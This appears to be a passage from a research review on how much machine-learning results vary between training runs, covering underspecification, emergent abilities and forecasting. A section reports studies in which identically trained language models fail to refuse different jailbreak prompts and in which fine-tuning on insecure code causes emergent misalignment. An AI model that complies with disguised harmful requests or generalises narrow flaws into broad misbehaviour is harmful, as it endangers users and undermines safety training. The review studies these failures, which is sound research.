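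Model size alone is a poor guide to the spread between runs, since the largest model in the table also has one of the larger spreads. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with training all the weights on a task of detecting unsafe prompts, using 15 seeds for each method, and the two standard deviations differed by a factor of five. A standard deviation from one training method may therefore be badly wrong for another, even on the same task.

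Variance estimates from three runs can also mislead. *AQLoRA* compared two methods on a smaller model, and after three runs each, the variance of one appeared to be 71 times that of the other. A fourth run of each reduced the ratio to 1.9. After six runs it was 1.2, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.22 points. Three runs of one method with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24, so nondeterminism alone was enough to produce almost the full spread, as in the image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained.

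The most useful σ for a forecast comes from repeated runs of a similar recipe, starting from the same stage and scored on the same test. If some runs fail or stop giving answers in the requested format, the forecaster also needs to know how often that happens. A first guess of 1 point for σ would have been far too low for the Greek experiment.

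## Models with the same test score that behave differently elsewhere

Two runs can score the same on one test and behave very differently on another. The standard deviation across runs on ordinary test questions may therefore be far too small for forecasting how a model will handle blurred photographs, unfamiliar accents or harmful requests.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. When those models behave differently on other data, the procedure and the test score are not enough to predict which kind of model a run will produce.

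D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic forecast that depends on a transmission rate β and an average length of infection D. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, the counts fit both a β of 0.4 with 5-day infections and a β of 0.3 with 10-day infections. But the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 15 percent in the first case and about 30 percent in the second. When they fitted such a model to early data, its forecast depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting.

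Underspecification differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data but poorly on new data from the same source. An ordinary held-out test exposes overfitting, but underspecified models all do well on it. Underspecification also differs from a large spread in test scores, because σ on the ordinary test can be almost zero while the models differ widely elsewhere.

Models can also fail because the training data don't match the data they are used on. One skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had made around suspicious lesions. A model had to use the marks to get the best score on the ordinary test, so retraining with another seed would probably have produced the same flaw. With an underspecified recipe, by contrast, a flaw appears in some runs but not in others.

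### Fifty image classifiers with nearly the same accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a large photograph collection called ImageNet, changing only the seed. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. Some used altered versions of the ordinary test photographs, and another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and places.

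| Test | Average accuracy (%) | σ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 such models would typically be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. The wider gap on pixelated photographs is the evidence of underspecification. All the models also did much worse on those photographs, but that alone would only show that the test was hard.

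Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted accuracy on the altered ones poorly. Two models also gave different answers for 16 percent of ordinary photographs and 51 percent of the less familiar ones in ObjectNet. A larger classifier pretrained on many more images averaged 46.2 percent on the contrast test, compared with 9.1 percent for the smaller one, but its standard deviation was also higher, at 1.9 points.

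D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The resulting models all had accuracies between 96.0 and 96.5 percent, but they differed in how much they relied on stereotypes about which professions women work in. The correlation between a model's choices and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, among different types of models.

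### How much of the spread on an ordinary test is real

Even on an ordinary test, small differences in score may be weak evidence of which model is better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 different seeds. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42 percent with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

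Jordan then split the test pictures into two halves. If some seeds had produced better models, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other.

This happens because each run's errors on different pictures are almost independent. Each picture has its own chance of error, and an error on one barely changes the chance of an error on another. For one pair of pictures, 36.2 percent of the runs got the first right and 60.7 percent got the second right. If these results were independent, 21.97 percent of the runs would get both right, and 21.83 percent did. The earlier formula for σ on benchmark questions, which also assumes independence, predicts a σ of 0.145 points for the whole test, close to the measured 0.149.

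The small remainder comes from real differences between the models. Jordan estimates how much the runs would differ if the supply of test pictures from the same source were unlimited. For a test with n pictures:

variance of true accuracy = n/(n − 1) × (measured variance − variance predicted by independent errors)

This gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points for true accuracy, compared with 0.149 for the measured score, so only about a twentieth of the measured variance reflects real differences in accuracy. Someone who trains many copies and publishes the highest-scoring one is mostly choosing a model that happened to do well on those particular test pictures.

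Jordan also explains why this luck has the size it does, using a property called calibration. Take a task with two classes, cat and not cat, and consider all the pictures that a share q of the runs call a cat. The runs are calibrated as a group if a share q of those pictures really are cats, which earlier research had found to be roughly true. The average error rate on these pictures is then

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

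For a single picture, the variance over runs of being right or wrong is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. If the errors are independent, it follows that

σ² ≈ error rate / (2n)

With an error rate of 5 percent on 10,000 pictures, σ is 0.16 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, and it matched the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). For tasks like these, a forecaster can therefore estimate σ from the error rate of a single run. With more than two classes, the formula gives only a lower limit on σ.

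The result doesn't hold for every kind of training. After only four passes through the data, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points, and nearly all of it came from real differences in accuracy between runs. When Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 points for the larger.

Training runs vary more in accuracy when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy, which was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on sketches. The cause of this difference is unknown.

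This fits what D'Amour and colleagues found. On the 50,000 pixelated photographs, independent errors could produce a σ of at most 0.18 points, but the measured σ was 2.4. Almost all of that spread therefore came from real differences between the models, even though they performed nearly equally well on familiar pictures.

### How the predictions of language models diverge

Language models from different seeds can become less alike even as all of them improve. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, with five seeds at each size from 14 to 410 million weights. They took 4,662 tokens of text and compared the probabilities that two runs gave to every possible next token s. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

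KL(p, p′) = Σ p(s) × ln(p(s) / p′(s))

The divergence is zero if the two models, p and p′, make identical predictions. If p gives two words a 50 percent chance each and p′ gives them 90 and 10 percent, it is 0.51 nats.

Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases:

| Training steps | What the models predict | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Little change |
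| 16 to 256 | Common tokens, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that increasingly depend on the context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | More stable predictions that use the context | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, even while the runs were diverging. In the last phase, runs of larger models became similar again faster, while runs at the smallest size ended about as different from each other as they had started. That phase began at about the time the models formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what came after it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilize training, but the timing alone can't establish this. They also warn that the gradual increase in the learning rate early in training may have affected the phases.

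The finished models agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and were further apart on rare tokens than they had been before training. Frequent tokens make up most of any text, so two runs can have nearly the same average loss but make quite different predictions for rare words.

Accuracy on grammar varies less between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 points of grammar under 96 training configurations. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nine in ten gaps were below 0.16. The largest gaps tended to be where accuracy was low, which suggests that separate runs mostly perform alike on grammar they have learned well.

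### Whether the models also differ inside

Models that make similar predictions may still arrive at them in different ways. To study this, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained each autoencoder on one run of a Pythia model with 70 million weights, then applied it to other runs. The autoencoders reconstructed the other runs' activity worse than a constant guess would have.

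This failure occurred mostly because the runs used different coordinates. After McCann rotated the activity with a single matrix for each pair of models, the autoencoders worked almost as well as on their original run. McCann concludes that the runs compute the same function, but this seems too strong, since Fehlauer and colleagues found lasting differences between the predictions of small Pythia models.

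A rotation also can't explain every internal difference. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how Pythia models with 14 million weights learn to interpret ambiguous words. Models trained with different seeds improved in much the same way, but their most important attention heads were in different layers.

Some apparent differences between runs may come from the autoencoder used to study them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that changing the autoencoder's seed changes many individual features, although the unstable features as a group cover much the same part of the model's activity. If a feature found in one run is missing from a second, researchers therefore need to check whether it also disappears when they retrain the autoencoder on the first run with a new seed.

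### Which harmful requests a model refuses

Developers usually test safety on one finished model, but another run of the same recipe may have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around safety training. They started with 75 pretrained models of a billion weights each, using three seeds for each of 25 datasets. Two copies of each model went through the same safety training with the examples in a different order, which gave 150 models. Every model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each.

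Chang and colleagues calculated the share of each model's 20 answers to each prompt that were not refusals. They then correlated these shares across prompts for each pair of models, correcting for the noise from having so few answers.

| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same dataset, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

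Pretraining a model again on the same data changed which prompts it failed to refuse almost as much as pretraining on different data did. The automated judge that labeled the answers missed some refusals, but the difference between the first two rows remained when two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers by hand.

These correlations also give a noise ceiling. A forecaster who knew a recipe's average refusal pattern exactly would reach a correlation of about 0.90 (√0.811) with the pattern of one new run. Knowing the pretraining data hardly helps predict this property, because the average over all the datasets would give 0.88 (√0.779).

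Knowing the seed hardly helps with prediction either. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using its original seed. Models from the original run and its repeats correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds. This agrees with Summers and Dinneen's finding that a one-bit change can produce nearly the full spread between runs.

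The data mattered more for the average rate at which models failed to refuse, accounting for 49 percent of its variance. The pretraining run accounted for 32 percent and the seed of the safety training for 19 percent. Even so, when Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, the datasets ranked in the opposite order from their full averages in 23 percent of cases.

Fine-tuning can weaken safety by an amount that depends on the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each model with five seeds, and harmfulness rose substantially every time. In the most extreme case, the final score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. A forecaster could have reliably predicted that harmfulness would rise, but not exactly how much.

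Very large models can also vary between seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow flaw, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. For DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, the effect on the alignment score was 3.06 with one seed and 4.42 with another. Of eleven models trained with two seeds, two showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. Those three changed in the same direction with both seeds, so the significance threshold makes them look less consistent than they were.

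### What a forecast of the test score leaves open

The noise floor depends on the property being forecast. For the 50 image classifiers, a forecaster who predicted every average exactly would still have an expected squared error of about 0.01 on ordinary photographs and 5.8 on pixelated ones, nearly 500 times as much.

Knowing a model's ordinary test score would only slightly reduce the higher minimum error in predicting its results on other data. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on ObjectNet, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* reports a more extreme case in speech models. Over six seeds, the share of words the models got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. The seed with the best result on the familiar recordings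 had the worst result on the different collection.

In some settings, training loss is a useful guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that models usually became more misaligned on unrelated questions as their loss on harmful training examples fell. At a given loss, the learning schedule made little difference. Because those experiments varied the schedule, they don't show how much models trained with different seeds would differ at the same loss.

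To predict some other behavior from a predicted loss, a forecaster needs evidence that the two are related across repeated runs of the same recipe. A relationship across different recipes isn't enough, because better recipes may improve both ordinary accuracy and accuracy on pixelated photographs even if the two accuracies are unrelated among runs of one recipe.

### Whether better specification would help

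In principle, researchers can remove underspecification by adding requirements. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this need not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test, since the acceptable models already score equally well on it. They found that a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records relied on the time of day, which may reflect hospital routine more than a patient's health. A version trained without the time was just as accurate on the ordinary test.

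Researchers can also train several models and keep the one that does best on a stress test. This works if the differences between runs are real. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best of ten classifiers on pixelated photographs would be about 3.7 points above average. Choosing the best of ten on the CIFAR-10 test would raise true accuracy by at most 0.05 points on average. Selecting from ten runs takes ten times as much training, and the forecaster then has to predict the best of ten runs instead of a single one.

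Using an additional test to choose a model may improve only what that test measures. Jordan compared the 1,000 classifiers' accuracy on five sets of pictures. The strongest relationship was between accuracy on sketches and accuracy on another set that also contained many sketches, and one accounted for only 14 percent of the variation in the other. For every other pair of sets, the figure was below 1 percent. A classifier chosen for its accuracy on sketches would therefore be about average on ObjectNet.

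More varied training data can narrow the range of models that different seeds produce, but it doesn't always. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) mixed examples favoring a grammatical rule based on word order with others favoring one based on sentence structure, using 50 seeds for each mix. Training was stable with little variety because the models memorized the examples, and with a lot of variety because they adopted a general rule. It was unstable in between, so adding some variety could make the outcome harder to predict.

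More training also had mixed effects on seed sensitivity in the speech models. Increasing the training data from 460 to 960 hours, with more varied recordings, made the seed matter less for most measures of fairness between groups of speakers. But increasing it from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings raised σ by 37 percent on the main measure, and training for three passes instead of one also raised it. Chang and colleagues compared 25 datasets with different sources and filtering methods, and with every one, a new pretraining seed substantially changed which harmful requests the model refused.

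## Abilities that some runs acquire and others do not

Repeated runs of a recipe sometimes fall into two groups with almost nothing in between. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight pretraining runs that differed only in their initial weights and data order. It reports their perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats per token, so lower is better. Five runs ended between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The average of all eight is about 22.8, but no run ended between 21.6 and 24.4.

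An outcome is bimodal if it falls into two separate clusters over seeds, such as success and failure. Let p be the share of runs that succeed, a their average score, and b the average score of the runs that fail. If s_a and s_b are the standard deviations within the two clusters, then

mean = p × a + (1 − p) × b

variance = p × s_a² + (1 − p) × s_b² + p(1 − p)(a − b)²

Suppose half the runs score about 90 and half about 10, with a standard deviation of 3 points in each cluster. The overall mean is 50 and the overall standard deviation is about 40. No run scores near 50, but a reader given only those two numbers might think the scores were scattered widely around it. The reader also couldn't tell whether a better recipe made more runs succeed or only raised the scores of the runs that already did.

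### Addition and counting with hundreds of seeds

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that these jumps come from a gradual change in the chance that a run succeeds. To see the whole distribution of results, they trained small language models on addition with 200 seeds per model size, and on counting with 250.

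In the addition task, the models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They wrote the digits of each answer in reverse order, and markers in the text showed which digits belonged together. In the counting task, they listed every whole number from one given number to another, with at most 30 numbers per list in training and 60 in testing.

None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. Once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, one cluster of runs succeeded while the rest still failed. (Each layer has one or more attention heads, which gather information from particular earlier tokens.) Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum size needed to learn the task. In still larger models, the share of runs with more than 20 percent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose gradually, but the most common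 result jumped at a single size.

Most researchers train only one model per size, which can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the chance of success at five sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, and one model is trained at each. There is a 57 percent chance that the results show a single jump, with every model up to some size failing and every larger one succeeding. That jump could fall between any two neighboring sizes. In another 41 percent of cases, a smaller model succeeds and a larger one fails, and in the remaining 2 percent all five models have the same result.

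Zhao and colleagues found both sudden and steady improvement in the counting task. They followed each seed number across model sizes and calculated two measures from earlier research:

linearity = total change ÷ root mean square of the steps

breakthroughness = total change ÷ root median square of the steps

Breakthroughness is high when the total change in score is large relative to the median step, where a step is the change in score between neighboring model sizes. The total change is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest-scoring model is smaller than the lowest-scoring one. One big jump among many small steps gives a high breakthroughness because it hardly affects the median. With the same data and hyperparameters, seed 93 had the sharpest jump and seed 205 the steadiest rise. There is nothing special about these two seeds, because the same seed gives unrelated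 starting weights in models of different sizes.

A larger model can be less likely to succeed. As Zhao and colleagues widened their four-layer counting models, average accuracy first fell and then rose. But the average among runs with at least 50 percent accuracy kept improving, so the dip came from a lower share of successful runs.

### The same split in a pretrained language model

Hundreds of full pretraining runs of a larger language model would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated them with the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model. They gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random values, then trained all the weights further on mixtures of news text and exam questions from MMLU. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time.

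| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU accuracy over 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or higher |
| More than 20% | About 25% or higher in every run |

Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so a score near zero means the model rarely gave a valid answer. The failed runs hadn't relearned the multiple-choice format, a problem similar to the missing answer lines in the Greek experiment.

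A version with 1.5 billion weights scored about 25 percent or higher in every run when 10 percent of its data came from MMLU. Its scores split into two clusters only when MMLU made up a smaller share of the data. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, but the larger model also made five passes through the data, while the smaller one made two.

The experiment's main limit is that only the upper part of the model started from random values. In all 80 runs, the lower layers came from the same pretraining run, which had already taught the model to answer such questions. The runs therefore measure how reliably a partly reset model recovers the ability, and the chance of acquiring it in full pretraining could be higher or lower.

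### Whether the scoring creates the two clusters

Skeptics of emergence have argued that all-or-nothing scoring makes smooth progress look sudden. If a model gets each digit right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets a 40-digit answer right only 1.5 percent of the time. At 99 percent per digit, that rises to 67 percent. A small difference in per-digit accuracy between seeds could therefore look as if one run had acquired the ability and another had not.

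Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation with a score that has no threshold. For each addition problem, they took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, and they averaged it over N problems:

error = (1/N) × Σ (largest value of −ln p(token) in the answer)

The measure is each run's error on its worst token, because mistakes are rare and an average over all tokens would hide them. The runs fell into two clusters on this measure. If the runs had differed only slightly in skill, their errors would have varied smoothly around a single peak.

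The split also persisted when Zhao and colleagues measured the Qwen models' loss on MMLU instead of their accuracy. They used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the mixture with 10 percent MMLU data, a distance as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. With 5 percent, the losses formed clusters among models that all had accuracies near zero.

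In contrast, the distribution of training loss over 80 seeds had one smooth peak, so a small standard deviation in overall loss is not evidence that every run has acquired a particular ability.

### When an ability appears during training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar differences between complete pretraining runs. They used the Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, for which van der Wal and colleagues had provided ten seeds per size. In one task, the prompt contained the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. They counted a model as having the ability if, at the end of training, it gave the correct next token the highest probability.

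In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, some of the smaller models never acquired the ability, but all ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26 percent. The researchers also searched each successful model's saved checkpoints for the first one with the ability. It appeared at very different steps even among models of the same size, though on average it appeared earlier in larger models.

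Harder tasks had thresholds at larger model sizes. One prompt tested whether a model could identify which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Models trained from most seeds still could not do this at around 124 million weights.

The probability of the correct token usually stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. At the same time, some attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on a few tokens (a sparse attention pattern). In the number task, one head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the matching place in the earlier list.

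Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether the earlier models failed because of their attention patterns. They ran the same prompt through the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it. For each attention head, they replaced the earlier checkpoint's pattern with the later one's and recorded how much the probability of the correct token rose. They then replaced the 16 patterns with the largest effects together. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, so the rest of the earlier network needed little change to do the task.

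The test can't show that the right attention would have been enough much earlier, because the checkpoints late in training are only 1,000 steps apart. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the result. Different prompts for the same task could start working at different steps, so a "point of emergence" may depend on the prompt as well as the ability.

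### Why larger models succeed sooner and more often

A sparse pattern is hard to find because only a few tokens matter and they could be any of many combinations. Baherwani and colleagues studied this with artificial data in which each output bit depended on a fixed subset of the 16 input bits. When each output depended on 8 bits, a small model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When they guided the model's attention toward the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Subsets of about half the bits were the hardest to learn, perhaps partly because there are more of them. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16 but only 560 ways to choose 3. Longer inputs also made the task harder.

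Larger models have more attention heads, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for useful patterns separately. If each of H heads has an independent chance q of finding the right pattern by the end of training, then

P(at least one head succeeds) = 1 − (1 − q)^H

If q is 5 percent, the chance of success is 34 percent with 8 heads and 81 percent with 32. Real heads aren't independent, and many tasks need several heads to learn complementary patterns, but the formula shows how adding heads could gradually raise the chance of success. Because q grows during training, the formula also explains why models with more heads succeed sooner. In the artificial tasks, adding heads improved learning even when each head was made smaller to keep the total width the same.

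But adding layers made the bit-selection task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. Making a model larger can also make the outcome less predictable. In a grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, three-layer models scored around 70 percent because they applied no rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some consistently applied the wrong rule and scored 0.

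### Forecasting a success or a failure

Near the threshold, the most useful forecast gives the probability that a run succeeds and its expected score if it does. A single predicted score can be badly misleading. The table shows the best single-score forecasts if failed runs score 0 and successful ones score 80. The typical error is the root-mean-square error when predicting the mean.

| Chance of success | Mean | Median | Typical error |
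|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |
| 10% | 8 | 0 | 24 |
| 30% | 24 | 0 | 37 |
| 50% | 40 | Anything from 0 to 80 | 40 |
| 90% | 72 | 80 | 24 |
| 99% | 79.2 | 80 | 8 |

As with the Brier score, the error is largest when success and failure are equally likely. The median, which minimizes expected absolute error, jumps from 0 to 80 as the chance of success passes 50 percent. A forecaster who slightly misjudges that chance could therefore miss by 80 points on most runs.

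The range of conditions in which some runs succeed and others fail can be narrow. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a tiny model with 11,856 weights on arithmetic problems. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new problems that can come long after a model has learned its training examples. On one task with 10,000 possible problems, none of ten runs succeeded when the training data included about 8 percent of them. Four of ten succeeded at 20 percent, and all ten did at 30 percent.

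In the uncertain region, the seed alone did not determine whether a run succeeded. When Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which changes the order in which numbers are added, 49 of 300 runs switched between success and failure despite unchanged seeds. The overall success rate showed no detectable change, so in this experiment the probability of success was a much more stable target for prediction than the result of any one run.

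The length of training also matters, because a run that looks like a failure may just need more time. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that is stuck in a poor solution until the randomness of its training steps pushes it out. If the chance of escape is the same at every step and the average wait is τ steps, then

P(success by step T) = 1 − exp(−T/τ)

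Half the average wait gives a 39 percent chance of success, and three times the average gives 95 percent.

If a run had the same chance of acquiring an ability at every step, the standard deviation of the wait would be as large as its average. Measured waits can vary much less. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) ran ten grokking recipes with five seeds each, and the standard deviation was typically 8 percent of the average wait. The largest value, 18 percent, came from a recipe so close to the threshold that chance could decide whether it succeeded within 150,000 steps. If waits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 18 percent of the average, 13 percent of runs succeed when training stops 20 percent before the average wait, and 87 percent succeed when it stops 20 percent after.

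For some abilities, researchers can even predict the step from the recipe. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fitted a formula for when induction heads appear, based on the batch size B and the number of tokens that the model reads at once, C:

number of updates = e^13.54 × B^−0.470 × C^−0.589

By this formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 28 percent. A forecaster can be nearly certain that induction heads will appear in a run that continues well past the predicted step.

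### Whether the largest models still have thresholds

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that tracking pretraining loss is key to understanding AI progress. The company published the losses of 13 models on a fixed held-out set of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

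The series has only one result for each model, so these levels may not be the thresholds they appear to be. Both a fixed threshold and a gradually rising chance of success would fit the results. Mathematical skill could also have improved smoothly and become noticeable only when models could complete whole proofs.

Run-to-run variance in the loss is probably a minor problem here. The gap between 0.76 and 0.70 is at least seven times the σ that researchers found in most small models, though those measurements used other data. Predicting what a model can do at a given loss is harder. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

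Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect later reinforcement learning, which has thresholds of its own. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion weights to write programs in an unfamiliar language. At first it solved none of the test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, because every answer got a reward of zero.

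Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for a while before returning to the all-or-nothing reward. The model solved less than 1 percent of the problems for about another 450 steps, then abruptly began solving nearly 100 percent. Anyone who stopped after 400 steps would have recorded a failure. This jump happened within one run, so repeated runs with different seeds would be needed to measure how much its timing depends on the seed.

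The largest models have many attention heads and train for a long time, so they should almost always acquire simple abilities. But developers also ask them to do harder things, and any model may have some abilities near its own threshold, which could appear in some runs and not others. Broad benchmarks could hide this variation. If a score depends equally on 100 independent skills, each with a 50 percent chance of appearing, its standard deviation across runs is only 5 points.

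Researchers still lack repeated runs of one large recipe, scored on a new ability near the point where the ability first appears. Baherwani and colleagues studied only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion weights, and the Qwen runs shared most of their pretraining. A laboratory could start more cheaply by repeating the reinforcement learning of a large model from one checkpoint. It would also need a test for the ability before any model has it, with a score that measures partial progress.

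## How close present forecasts come to the limit set by noise

Most researchers who test forecasts run each experiment only once, so they can't tell a forecaster's mistakes from random variation between runs. A few have measured that variation, which lets them estimate how much better their forecasters could do.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built the first benchmark for this kind of forecasting. The forecaster reads descriptions of two methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two jailbreaking methods, and predicts which one won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and human checkers corrected the rest, which gave 1,585 test pairs. In every pair, at least one method came out after the training cutoff of OpenAI's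 GPT-4.1.

A system combining GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs, with a program that finds and summarizes related papers was right 77 percent of the time. On 45 harder pairs about language models, it got 29 right (64.4 percent), while the majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9 percent). Luck could explain some of that gap. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the system got 21 right (63.6 percent), with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 47 to 78 percent.

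Without fine-tuning, the models of early 2025 scored about 50 percent or less, partly because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two methods swapped places in the question. Guessing separately for each order would score 25 percent under this rule. Newer models forecast much better without special training.

Wen and colleagues took their answers from published tables, so they have no estimate of how often repeating the training runs would change the winner. Deciding the winner by a majority of several benchmarks reduces the noise from the choice of questions, but a lucky training run can raise all of a model's scores together. A perfect forecaster would also score 77 percent if every pair differed by about 1.05σ, but if the differences were much larger, 77 percent would be far below the limit.

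The same problem affects a larger test. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, used 18,438 pairs of solutions to machine-learning tasks. Language models that first read a checked analysis of the data picked the better solution 61.5 percent of the time. A perfect forecaster would do no better on pairs that differed by only 0.4σ, so the lower score does not show that these forecasts were worse than those that scored 77 percent.

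### Predicting the size of a change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used eight small machine-learning competitions, such as recognizing dog breeds and predicting taxi fares, and began each with a working solution of middling quality. Three language models proposed changes, half meant to raise the score and half to lower it, then programmed and ran them. Of 288 changes, 269 were usable. Five models predicted the new score from the task, the code, the current score and the proposed change. To pool the tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the score changes on that task.

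Claude Opus 5.5 made the best forecasts, with an R² (squared correlation) of 0.49 between its predictions and the results. The other models ranged from 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 0.13 for Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82 percent of the time, and Kimi K3 did so 69 percent of the time. Many of the changes had almost no effect, so the direction in those cases could easily depend on chance.

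Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so they say they don't know how well a perfect predictor could do. The forecasts partly answer this, because a forecast's expected R² can't exceed the reliability of the results (the share of their variance that isn't noise). Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments, so noise was probably at most about 6 percent of the variance on that task, though there were only about 36 changes per task and a few large ones can dominate R². On dog breeds it reached only 0.39. In one dog-breed experiment, a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights raised the score by 1.00 standard deviation, although Opus 5.5 had predicted a drop of 1.29. Without repeat runs, nobody can tell how much of that miss was noise.

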